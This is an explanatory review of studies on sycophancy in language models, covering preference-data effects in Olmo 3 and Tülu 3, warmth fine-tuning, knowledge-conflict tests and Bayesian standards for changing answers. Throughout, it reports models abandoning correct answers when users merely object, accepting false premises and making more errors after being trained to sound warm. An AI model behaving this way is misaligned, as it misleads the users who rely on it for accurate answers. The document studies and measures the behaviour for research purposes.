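*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect of DPO in the same version of Olmo 3. The study used 1,000 MMLU questions that all 49 of its models answered correctly, which avoids SycEval's problem of a changing set of questions. The user then challenged each answer in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." None of the challenges suggested another answer, and the model had to reply with a single letter. Olmo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after RLVR.

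Olmo 3's preference data has two main parts of equal size. In the first, each pair has a preferred answer from a large Qwen3 model and a rejected answer from a small one. In the second, GPT-4.1 judged answers from 23 open models. When Blank and colleagues trained the SFT version on each part alone, the switching rate reached 38.1% with the Qwen3 pairs (35% in the main text) and 21.1% with the GPT-judged pairs.

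Their explanation is that DPO copies the difference between the two models that wrote the answers. The large Qwen3 model changed its answer when challenged 13.6% of the time and the small one only 0.6%, a ratio of more than 20 to 1. If one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of a ratio: the first model's probability of giving an answer divided by the second model's. Behaviour that is rare in both models but much more common in the first can therefore earn a high reward. This would explain why the newly trained model changed its answer nearly three times as often as the large model, whose answers it was trained to prefer.

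Blank and colleagues tested the idea by training 15 versions of Olmo 3 on the same prompts, with answers from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the switching rates of the two models in each pair accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained versions switched. When they swapped the two original Qwen3 models, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones in DPO, the switching rate fell to 0.6%.

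Some individual results don't fit the expectation that preferring a less sycophantic model's answers produces a less sycophantic model. Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters switched slightly less often than Qwen3 with 4 billion, 5.3% against 6.7%. But preferring the larger model's answers gave Olmo 3 a switching rate of 24.5%, while preferring the smaller model's gave it a rate of 6.6%. Something else that comes with size, such as a more accommodating style, may have mattered there. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the larger Olmo 2 model switched less than the smaller one, and preferring its answers also led to less switching.

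The preference data contained no obvious examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of it consisted of conversations with more than one turn, and a search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact. The preferred answer did not accept a false correction in any of those. Claude Sonnet 5 rated every pair for agreement with the user's position and found it in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

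A developer who inspected these pairs would have expected them to make a model *more* willing to correct its users. Applying the covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues to the training prompts alone would lead to the same prediction. But the theorem doesn't cover how a model will generalise from ordinary requests to a user who insists that the model is wrong.

Blank and colleagues found the same effect with six other methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers: KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two versions of APO, which was used to train SmolLM3. The switching rate after each was between 32% and 45%, although the model with the highest rate failed to give a readable answer about half the time. SFT on the preferred answers alone raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. So imitating the preferred answers, written by the large Qwen3 model and others, made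 Olmo 3 somewhat more sycophantic, but the contrast with the rejected answers had a larger effect.

Removing the pairs responsible was difficult. The researchers ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between the two answers, measured in the model's activations, matched the change DPO had made to the model. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs chosen this way had reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63%. Here, removing 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy.

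Training on random samples of the Qwen3 pairs suggests why. The switching rate was 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000, about the same as with the full 260,000. If the signal is spread thinly across the dataset, any filter that leaves 75,000 typical pairs will leave the sycophancy too. Blank and colleagues estimate that over 70% of the data could be discarded without affecting the sycophancy. They advise taking preferred and rejected answers from models that are about equally sycophantic, for instance by letting a judge choose from a large pool.

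### Whether the two studies conflict

The two papers' measurements of the same models mostly agree, although their titles suggest opposite conclusions about preference training. Both found that DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to abandon a correct answer and Olmo 3 more likely to do so. For Olmo 3, however, Yang and colleagues measured a rise of 3.3 points, while Blank and colleagues measured a rise of 19.1.

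Much of this gap probably comes from the wording of the challenges. SycEval's challenges always propose a wrong answer, while the 11 in the other study never do. Blank and colleagues also tried six challenges that named a wrong option, such as "But isn't the answer B?", and got very different results.

| Switched to a wrong answer (%) | No answer suggested | Wrong answer suggested |
|---|---|---|
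| Olmo 3, after SFT | 12.5 | 97.5 |
| Olmo 3, after DPO | 31.6 | 96.7 |
| Olmo 3, after RLVR | 33.0 | 94.5 |
| Tülu 3, after SFT | 11.4 | 71.4 |
| Tülu 3, after DPO | 7.0 | 61.2 |
| Tülu 3, after RLVR | 5.3 | 65.7 |
| Tülu 3, after DPO on new Qwen3 pairs | 27.0 | 59.7 |

After SFT, Olmo 3 already gave in almost every time the user named a wrong option, so DPO could hardly increase that rate. But DPO did make the model more likely to change a correct answer when the user objected without proposing another. A test in which the user always proposes an answer would largely miss this change.

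The last row comes from an experiment in which Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but replaced the answers with ones from the large and small Qwen3 models. Training on the new data made Tülu 3 more sycophantic by one measure and less by another. The model gave in to bare objections more than twice as often, but the rate at which it accepted a named wrong answer fell from 71.4% to 59.7%.

The remaining disagreement is about how far each result extends. The 97.5% figure supports Yang and colleagues, because it shows that extreme deference can exist before any preference training. It doesn't show whether pre-training or SFT produced that deference, since Blank and colleagues tested no base versions of these models. The Qwen3 pairs show that preference training can add a great deal of sycophancy if developers build the pairs in a particular way. Tülu 3's original pairs, which a GPT model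 judged, did not have this effect. No single training stage is therefore responsible in all models, because the source depends on the data and the kind of sycophancy.

Neither study examined the process critics usually have in mind, in which people compare answers and a reward model is trained on their choices. For Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, the preferred answers were chosen by AI judges or according to which of two models was larger. The evidence on training with human comparisons, such as Sharma and colleagues' work on Claude 2, is mixed. All the models that Yang and Blank trained or compared across stages had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may behave differently.

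Yang and colleagues argue from their results that if sycophancy comes from SFT data, the developers who select that data are more to blame than the users whose preferences supposedly reward flattery. The work on Qwen3 pairs supports this, since developers also chose which models would write the answers.

### Training a model to sound warm

Another experiment shows that SFT can make a model more sycophantic even when the training examples are meant to keep every fact intact. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five finished chat models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, on real conversations in which they had rewritten the chatbot's replies in a warmer style. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025),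 includes the rewriting instructions, which were to keep the factual content the same but also to use reassurance, validation of the user's feelings and the tone of a trusted friend.

The warm models made more errors than the originals on all four sets of questions. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. Overall, warmth training raised the probability of an error by 7.4 points.

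These figures are smaller than those in the abstract, which gives increases of 10 to 30 percentage points. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), a summary by the researchers' own institute, the Oxford Internet Institute, reports "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is a different quantity. If a model is wrong 20% of the time, a rise of 10 percentage points brings its error rate to 30%, while 10 per cent more mistakes brings it to only 22%. The average relative increase in the study was about 60%, because some of the original error rates were low.

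When users added a false belief to the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Not all of this gap is sycophancy, since the warm models were less accurate even when the user expressed no belief. The false belief added about 4 points. Emotion also widened the gap, to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 12.1 when the user expressed both an emotion and a false belief.

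To check whether any retraining would have had the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so warmth is a more likely cause than retraining itself. The warm models also gave shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the overall effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

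Some of the new errors expressed too much doubt. When asked whether the Moon landings were authentic, the original model confirmed that they were, but one warm model replied that opinions differed. Training that makes a model more agreeable can therefore make it less certain, even when the evidence is overwhelming.

The results show that SFT alone can produce sycophancy, as Yang and colleagues suspect. But the study can't show how much ordinary SFT contributes, because it used examples chosen for warmth and models that had already been through post-training. Preference training might have a similar effect if raters reward warm answers, but the study did not test that.

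### Whether rewarding agreement damages calibration

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) directly tested whether rewarding a model for agreement also distorts its confidence. If it did, the critics' two complaints would have a common cause. The study trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on trivia questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model agreed. A reply earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for disagreeing and earned 0.2 for anything else, with up to 0.5 points more for words such as "definitely". Sahoo then measured calibration on 1,000 MMLU questions, using the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters.

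The ECE rose from 0.097 before this training to 0.103 after it. The p-value was 0.38, so a difference at least this large would occur 38% of the time even if the training had no effect on calibration. A control version trained with SFT on correct trivia answers had an ECE of 0.099. The experiment does not establish the "collapse" in the paper's title, and Sahoo states that the effect is not statistically significant.

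The result also doesn't show that rewarding agreement is harmless to calibration. Sahoo estimates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.006 would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. It is also unclear whether the training made the model sycophantic, because the paper doesn't report how often the model agreed with users afterwards. The planted answers came from other trivia questions and were often absurd. In one prompt, the user suggested that Keanu Reeves painted works by Degas, and the model pointed out the mistake even before training.

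The reward may not have punished such corrections consistently, because it detected disagreement by searching for particular words, and the part of the Degas reply that Sahoo quotes contains none of them. The MMLU questions included no user opinions, so the test would have missed any overconfidence that appears only when the model is agreeing with someone.

Sahoo also reports that the sycophancy-trained model had a "structured residual" of miscalibration after a mathematical correction to its probabilities. Its ECE after the correction was 0.042, compared with 0.037 for the control. But the model with no extra training had the highest ECE of the three, 0.060, so the remaining error can't be attributed to the reward for agreement.

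## Experiments with evidence that contradicts what a model has learned

A user who types "are you sure?" gives a chatbot almost no reason to change its answer. To test whether tuned models dismiss real evidence, researchers give a model a text that contradicts something it learned in training and check whether its answer matches the text or its training. They call the contradiction a knowledge conflict.

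### How the experiments work

Researchers usually first ask a model questions without any supporting text and keep the ones it answers correctly. They then write a text that gives a different answer, put it in the prompt and ask again. The model can follow the text, repeat the answer it learned, or do neither. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) credits Longpre and colleagues with formalising this kind of conflict in 2021, and distinguishes it from contradictions between two supplied texts and from inconsistencies within a model's own knowledge.

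The supplied text is nearly always false, because researchers need an answer that the model could only have taken from the text. A model that rejects the text is therefore usually right about the world, although it may fail a user who wanted an answer based on the document. Following the text is also ambiguous, since the model may be treating the task as a reading exercise. Researchers could use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the text should change the answer, but only if the experiment specified how reliable the text was, and most don't.

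### Short claims and detailed passages

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of three small models: Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, both with 3 billion parameters, and Gemma 3, with 4 billion. It used 764 facts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma. Most were about which sport an athlete plays, and the rest were about official languages, company headquarters and capital cities.

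Each false claim came in two forms. The short form was one sentence, such as a statement that the capital of Russia is Tokyo. The coherent form added invented support, such as a reference to the Russian government's website and a claim that Tokyo has the country's royal palace.

| Followed the false claim (%) | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, short | 67.5 | 26.3 |
| Qwen, short | 64.5 | 22.0 |
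| Gemma, short | 87.0 | 36.9 |
| Llama, coherent | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen, coherent | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma, coherent | 99.7 | 99.2 |

The tuned models followed short false claims 41 to 50 percentage points less often than the base models. Most of this difference disappeared when the claim came with a passage. If tuning had made the models reject anything that contradicted what they had learned, they would have rejected the passages too.

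Pandere and colleagues describe rejecting short claims as the calibrated response, plausibly so, because a bare assertion that Lionel Messi plays basketball is poor evidence. But the passages were also false, and the tuned models accepted at least 88% of them. For well-known facts, this looks more like accepting weak evidence than ignoring good evidence.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of the result. The short prompt gave the false sentence and then repeated its opening, stopping just before the answer. A base model would tend to complete the repeated sentence with the same false answer, whatever it had learned about Russia. The tuned models may have copied less. The coherent prompt repeated the false answer three to five times and, in the example given, ended with an explicit question, like a reading test. The two prompts differed in length, repetition and layout as well as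 in how much support they gave the false answer.

Both versions of each model received identical text with no chat markers. This makes the comparison fair, but it isn't how people use tuned models. The experiment also compared only base models with finished ones, so it can't show whether preference training caused the change.

### What changes inside the models

Pandere and colleagues also asked whether tuning creates new mechanisms for handling contradictions or adjusts existing ones. They examined attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one part of a text to another. For each head, they estimated how much a small change in its output would shift the model from the learned answer towards the one in the prompt.

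With short claims, eight or nine of the ten most influential heads in each base model were still among the top ten after tuning. Only two or three heads per model switched between favouring the prompt and favouring memory. The researchers conclude that tuning changes how strongly the same heads act.

To test whether these heads affect the answer, they ran an ablation, an experiment that disables part of a model. They replaced the outputs of the five heads that most favoured the prompt with those heads' average outputs. The rate at which the base models followed short false claims then fell by 83 points for Gemma, 41 for Qwen and 31 for Llama. The tuned models' rate fell by 34, 12 and 10 points, but it was lower to begin with. Disabling five random heads from the same half of the network changed the rate by 3 points or less on average.

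Tuned models can therefore still follow a text that contradicts what they have learned. This fits the passage results, in which the same models accepted nearly everything. It is less certain that a fixed set of attention heads generally controls whether a model follows the text or what it has learned, because *Memory vs. Context?* cites an experiment in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

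### How reliance on context changes during instruction tuning

Comparing a model only before and after tuning can miss changes in between. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested models repeatedly during supervised fine-tuning on instructions and found that the models relied on the supplied text more at first, then less. This happened in Llama 2, Mistral and Pythia models with about 7 billion parameters each, and with three sets of instructions.

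The tests included altered biographies of 500 real people and 400 questions about passages describing invented world events. In another test, the model had to end a famous saying with the wrong word, such as completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Goyal and colleagues trained Llama 2 on a set of instructions called TULU. The rate at which it followed the prompt rose from about 30% before training to a peak of 60%, then fell to 35%. On the invented events, the rate rose from 40% to almost 90% before it began to decline.

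The model's average score on standard benchmarks kept rising, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the decline. SFT first made Llama 2 follow the prompt more often, then reversed most of that gain. At the later measurement, the model still followed the prompt slightly more often than it had before training, so it was no more resistant to new information than the base model. Pandere and colleagues, by contrast, measured a large net drop with short claims.

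Goyal and colleagues looked for the cause by removing different examples from Alpaca, another set of instructions. Removing the 5% or so that named countries or their capitals did not prevent the decline on questions about capitals, so the model had not just memorised facts that contradicted the test. Keeping only the roughly 30% of examples that came with a supporting text did not help either. But the decline almost disappeared when they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could best predict without the text.

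Their explanation is that a supporting text is sometimes redundant. A model needs the passage about a girl called Emmy to answer which instrument she played, but it may have already learned that Einstein played the violin. Early in training, the model makes its largest errors on questions like the one about Emmy, and correcting them trains it to use the text. Once it does this well, more of the remaining error comes from questions like the one about Einstein. Relying on memory reduces that error, so training starts to push the model back towards what it had already learned. Goyal and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs in a simplified one-layer network, under assumptions about the data.

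This process can happen when a model imitates correct answers that agree with correct texts, even if nobody prefers confident or agreeable answers.

As a possible remedy, Goyal and colleagues added training examples in which the text contradicts the model's knowledge and the correct response follows the text. With these examples, equal to 10% of the Alpaca dataset, the model relied more on the altered biographies but did no better on the sayings. Its accuracy on SQuAD, an ordinary reading test, fell from 76% to 62%.

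Other research also points to the composition of the training data. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that models became worse at using information from the user's text after SFT, and linked this loss to the chat template. Few examples in the three instruction datasets it examined depended on such a text, which supports the paper's hypothesis that models learn to give the user's words less weight. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues) found that models trained on examples with supporting texts relied more on the text provided and less on stored knowledge.

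### What preference training adds

In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) separated the effects of SFT, DPO and RLVR. They tested two Llama and two OLMo 2 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and measured which features of a text predicted that a model would use it.

SFT had similar effects in all four. The models became more inclined to use texts that were short, fluent and worded like the question. These features make a text easy to use but are weak evidence that it is true. A tuned model could therefore overlook an awkwardly written correction and accept a polished false one, even if it has no general tendency to resist evidence.

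The effect of DPO depended on its data. It returned these sensitivities to roughly their pre-SFT levels in the smaller Llama model, but strengthened the bias towards texts worded like the question in the larger one, which was trained on different pairs. Wangsajaya and colleagues attribute this to differences between the preferred and rejected answers in the training pairs. The direction of the bias after DPO broadly matched those differences on two question sets, but less consistently on a claim-checking task. RLVR mostly preserved the direction of DPO's effects.

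The smaller Llama model also showed no noticeable drop in how often its answers followed texts that contradicted its knowledge. On the two question sets with such texts, its answers matched the text about 80% to 90% of the time throughout both SFT and DPO.

Preference training can make a model rely almost entirely on the prompt when the prompt contradicts what the model has learned. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) used DPO to train five models that developers had already tuned, with pairs designed to make them follow the supplied text. They then tested the models with contradictory texts, counting only answers that matched either the text or what the model had learned. The share that followed the text rose from 45% to 97% for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, and all five models ended between 94% and 98%.

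The gain was smaller on a different test, where DPO raised the rate for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 from 56% to 65% and SFT on conflicting examples raised it to 62%. These results show that preference training doesn't always make a model favor what it learned over contradictory evidence. They don't show that DPO is inherently stronger than SFT, because the two methods used different data and amounts of training. A model that follows 97% of contradictory texts would also be easy to mislead with false ones.

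### Plausible and implausible contradictions

How much a model should rely on a text depends on what the user asks it to do. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied the task and the plausibility of the contradiction while keeping the knowledge fixed. They tested GPT-5.2 and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted an answer as something a model already believed only if the model gave it in response to several wordings of the question.

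One question was about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model attributed them to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, a plausible contradiction might be that the gravity of Mars caused them, while an implausible one was that a dance party did. In one task the model had to answer only from the passage, and in another it had to ignore the passage and answer from memory.

When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 still relied too much on its memory, and was about 31 percentage points less accurate with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed with its memory. When told to use only its memory, it answered correctly 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, but relied too much on passages that contradicted its memory. Its accuracy fell to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one.

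The instructions specified which source to use, so a passage's plausibility should not have mattered, though it should when a model's task is to find the true answer. The 33.7% figure measures a failure to follow instructions more than gullibility, because the plausible passages came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer. Sun and colleagues tested no base models, so their results can't show how much of either error comes from tuning.

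They also found that repeating a passage could increase reliance on it at least as much as adding an explanation of the contradiction. Repetition provides no new evidence, so it should not change a reader's confidence. Repetition may account for some of the difference between the short claims and the coherent passages that Pandere and colleagues used.

Models can also favour their own knowledge when they judge other answers. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge an answer about whether people can treat a toothache at home, and told it that the reference answer was yes. The answer being judged also said yes, but it repeated absurd advice from the passage, such as putting motor oil on the tooth, and GPT-4o marked it wrong. If developers used such a judge to build preference data, models trained on that data might learn to reject texts they had been told to follow, although Sun and colleagues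 did not test this.

In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) suggest that alignment training makes models less likely to accept premises that contradict what they have learned. They told GPT-4o and GPT-5 to suppose, for instance, that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and asked whether heavy rain would then promote cactus growth. Accuracy on such questions was close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with at least 90% when the premise agreed with what the model had learned.

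The experiment did not compare models before and after alignment training. Yamin and colleagues also trained small models from scratch, with no alignment training, and fine-tuning still had limited success in teaching them to combine a new premise with stored facts. The difficulty can therefore arise without alignment training. The test also used hypothetical premises, not evidence, so a model that fails it might still respond well to a reliable report.

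### A puzzle with a known right answer

None of these experiments can establish exactly how much a model should have changed its answer. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by creating both the models' prior knowledge and the evidence. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games, so they knew how often the models had seen each rule hold or fail.

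In one game, a locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and the player has a key and another tool, such as a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the other tool never does. In a few playthroughs the rule has changed, so the key never works and the other tool always does. When the key fails, the game returns only "nothing", which could mean bad luck or a changed rule.

Suppose the rule changes in 5% of games, so the odds that it has changed start at 1 to 19. A failure is certain if the rule has changed and has a 20% chance if it hasn't, so each failure multiplies the odds by 5. They become 5 to 19 after one failure, 25 to 19 after two and 125 to 19 after three. The probability that the rule has changed rises from 5% to 21%, then 57%, then 87%.

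The best choice also depends on how many attempts are left. If the player has one attempt left and the probability of a change is p, the hammer works with probability p and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − p). The hammer is better when p exceeds 0.8/1.8, or 44%. The player should therefore try the key again after one failure and switch to the hammer after two.

The training games came from a scripted player that, after each failure, switched tools with a probability equal to its belief that the rule had changed. The models learned to do nearly the same. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them only for leaving the room in time. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the two tools before and after this training.

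| Situation | Probability that the rule has changed | Choice of hammer before reinforcement learning | Choice of hammer afterwards | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule changes in 5% of games, one failure | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| Rule changes in 5% of games, two failures | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| Rule changes in 30% of games, one failure | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

Reinforcement learning made the models more decisive. They switched less often when the evidence was too weak to justify switching and more often when it was strong enough. One might have expected the training to make them stubborn, because the key usually works and so earns most of the rewards. On new problems, the training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible player.

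The models' choices no longer matched the probability that the rule had changed. The models moved towards always picking the better tool, as the theory of pass-or-fail rewards predicts, so their choices can't be read as beliefs.

### When the right response is rare

The models improved only if they already switched from the key to the hammer often enough for training to reward it. To make switching rarer, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues replaced most of the training games with ones in which the player kept trying the key until it had failed four times. When the player switched after two failures in 1 in 232 such decisions or fewer, none of 90 training runs taught a model to switch. Reinforcement learning instead strengthened the habit of trying the key, and cut the already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half.

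This happens because the algorithm compares a group of several attempts at the same problem. If all of them fail, no attempt looks better than the others and the model learns nothing. The model can learn to switch only from a group in which at least one attempt uses the hammer and wins. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues estimated before training how many such groups each run would contain. The chance of learning to switch was one in ten for runs with about 10 expected groups of this kind, one in two for runs with about 35, and nine in ten for runs with about 80.

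Each of the 210 runs was tested on nine rules. In 138 runs the model learned to switch on none of them, in 53 it learned to switch on all nine, and only 19 runs fell in between. The models seem to have learned a general policy of trying the other tool after repeated failures. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points.

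More training could overcome the problem. At the level where switching had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave 20 new runs four or eight times as much training, and 15 learned to switch. In this narrow setting, a strong KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting point, made the habit harder to unlearn, but not impossible. Runs with the penalty needed about one and a half times as many successful groups to learn to switch.

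The threshold of 35 applies to this game and training method, and would not carry over to a chatbot. Most of the models had about 11 million parameters and the largest had 85 million, while even a small chatbot has billions. The reward also depended on whether the player escaped, and no rater was involved. A rater who disliked changes of mind could reward a model for trying the key again even when it should switch.

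The count of successful groups doesn't apply directly to DPO, because its training pairs supply the preferred answer and the model doesn't have to find it by trial. This difference may not explain why DPO helped so much in the experiments by Gupta and Gupta, while five versions of a common RLVR algorithm raised reliance on the text by less than 4 percentage points. They tested a similar explanation by first using SFT to make the models give the text's answer more often, and the same reinforcement learning then added only 0.1 points. Four of the five versions also didn't directly reward following a contradictory text, so they did little to encourage it.

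Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made a preliminary check on a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They described the games in ordinary language and told the model that even the right tool fails about 20% of the time. Post-training made the model more likely to switch after one failure. The final version switched 74% of the time when its expectations about the rule were strongest and 95% when they were weakest. The researchers could not say whether it switched too readily, because they did not know exactly how strong those expectations were, but they found no sign that post-training had made it less responsive to contrary evidence.

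## Experiments with users who disagree

A user who contradicts a chatbot may have a good source, a hunch, or no reason beyond annoyance. The chatbot should respond differently in each case, so researchers need a standard for when it should change its answer before they can call a changed answer a mistake.

### When changing an answer is a mistake

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, use Bayes' rule as the standard for how a model should respond to disagreement on questions with two possible answers. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and a source that is right 70% of the time gives the other answer. The odds that the model is right fall from 4 to 1 to 1.7 to 1 (4 × 0.3/0.7), or 63%, so the model should keep its answer but be less confident in it. If the source is right 90% of the time, the odds fall to 0.44 to 1, or 31%, and the model should switch. In general, a model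 should switch only if the source's reliability exceeds the model's confidence. A source that is right half the time should have no effect on the model's confidence.

Switching answers because a reliable enough source disagrees is justified, but switching because an unreliable source disagrees or the user is displeased is capitulation.

Counts of changed answers mix sycophancy with justified changes of mind. Suppose a model is 70% sure of each of 1,000 answers, and 700 of them are right. A user checks every answer against a source that is right 90% of the time and objects whenever the source gives a different answer. The user will object to 270 of the 300 wrong answers and 70 of the 700 right ones. The model should switch all 340 times, because most of the answers the user objects to are wrong. A benchmark that counts every switch as an error would penalise the model for 270 corrections.

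The number of right answers that a model abandons measures capitulation only if the user's objections contain too little evidence to justify a switch. In this example, a model that followed Bayes' rule perfectly would abandon every right answer that the user challenged, so it would get the worst possible score.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) proposes two separate conditions. A model is pressure-independent if an authority's assertion does not change the probabilities of its answers at all. It is evidence-responsive if different supporting texts lead to different probabilities. Both conditions are crude, because a model that gave any weight to an expert's word would fail the first, and a change of any size in any direction would satisfy the second. The paper also calls a model sycophantic if it fails either condition, so a stubborn model that ignored both pressure and evidence would count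 as sycophantic.

Atri's *The Epistemic Cost of Preference Optimization* also proposes to examine pressure and evidence together, using a "pressure ladder" and an "evidence toggle". So far this is only a protocol with a feasibility pilot.

### Advice of stated reliability

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared several chat models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The researchers asked each model which of two latitudes was correct for a particular city. They then showed it another language model's answer, along with that model's stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% (chance) to 100%. The researchers had invented this second model, so they could have it agree with the first answer, contradict it or give no answer.

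They also either left the model's first answer visible in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". They could measure the model's confidence in an answer, delete the answer, and ask again, which is impossible with people because they remember what they said.

Each question had 36 versions, which combined three kinds of advice, six levels of accuracy and two ways of displaying the first answer. The researchers used 2,000 questions for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, 500 each for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, and 150 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens, after adjusting the temperature to bring the probabilities closer to the models' accuracy. OpenAI did not provide these probabilities for o1-preview, so the researchers could only count its changed answers.

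The last six rows of the table show a model's final confidence in its first answer minus the confidence that Bayes' rule would give, in percentage points. Positive figures mean overconfidence.

| | Gemma 3, 12B | Gemma 3, 27B | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched after contrary advice, own answer hidden | 85.0% | 73.8% | 87.9% | 81.8% |
| Switched after contrary advice, own answer visible | 39.2% | 39.2% | 83.8% | 36.2% |
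| No advice, hidden | +0.1 | −7.9 | −15.4 | – |
| No advice, visible | +21.0 | +14.4 | +13.6 | – |
| Agreeing advice, hidden | +5.1 | +2.7 | −1.5 | – |
| Agreeing advice, visible | +9.0 | +6.9 | +4.7 | – |
| Contrary advice, hidden | −30.0 | −33.8 | −31.2 | – |
| Contrary advice, visible | +8.6 | +0.7 | −25.0 | – |

Seeing its own answer made each model more confident in it, even without advice. The answer came from the model's own knowledge, so it should not have counted as new evidence. The smaller Gemma model never changed its answer when it could see it and received no advice. GPT-4o changed its answer 0.7% of the time in this condition, compared with 35.2% when its answer was hidden.

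With the first answer hidden, contrary advice lowered confidence more than Bayes' rule would justify, by 2.6 times the justified amount in the smaller Gemma model, 3.4 times in the larger one and 2.4 times in GPT-4o. Agreeing advice raised confidence by only 1.1 to 1.3 times the justified amount.

These ratios may exaggerate the contrast, because confidence has less room to rise than to fall. A model that is 80% sure of its answer should become 90% sure after receiving advice that agrees with it and is 70% reliable. The model can overshoot this rise by a factor of about 2 at most, because confidence stops at 100%. Equally reliable advice against its answer should lower its confidence by 17 points, and the model could overshoot that drop by a factor of nearly 5. GPT-4o was also 15 points underconfident without any advice, so the second message must have caused part of its drop.

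The confidence levels above which the smaller Gemma model usually kept its answer are harder to explain away. When the advice was 50% accurate, the model switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above 77%. For advice that was 60% and 70% accurate, the thresholds were 92% and 96%. By the Bayesian standard, the three thresholds should have been 50%, 60% and 70%.

Kumaran and colleagues ran three further experiments to find out why a visible answer has such an effect:

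- To check whether Gemma just copied its earlier answer, they asked which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced the model's answer with the wrong one. It changed the planted wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own right ones only 8.8% of the time, so it was not just copying.
- To check whether Gemma gave text in the prompt more weight than facts from its training, they invented cities and listed all the latitudes in the prompt. The model still switched less often when it could see its answer (17.2% against 33.2%).
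- When they attributed the first answer to another language model, the effect disappeared. Gemma switched 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

The third result suggests that the source of the answer matters, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found for stated confidence. However, the prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which may have led Gemma to disregard that model's answer.

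### How one model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

In an ordinary conversation, the model's earlier answer stays visible. This raises its confidence too much, while contrary advice lowers it too much, and the final confidence shows only the combined effect. In the larger Gemma model, the two errors almost cancelled out. Its average confidence after contrary advice was within a point of the Bayesian value, so it would have passed a test that left its answer visible. In GPT-4o, contrary advice had a much stronger effect, and the model switched nearly as often with its answer visible as with it hidden.

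The same chatbot can therefore become surer of its answer simply as a conversation continues, and then abandon that answer because of a source that is barely better than chance. How readily a model switches also depends on the question. When its answer was hidden, the smaller Gemma model almost always switched if its initial confidence was below a certain level, and abruptly stopped switching above it. This model would therefore seem stubborn in a test of mostly easy questions and easily swayed in a test of mostly hard ones.

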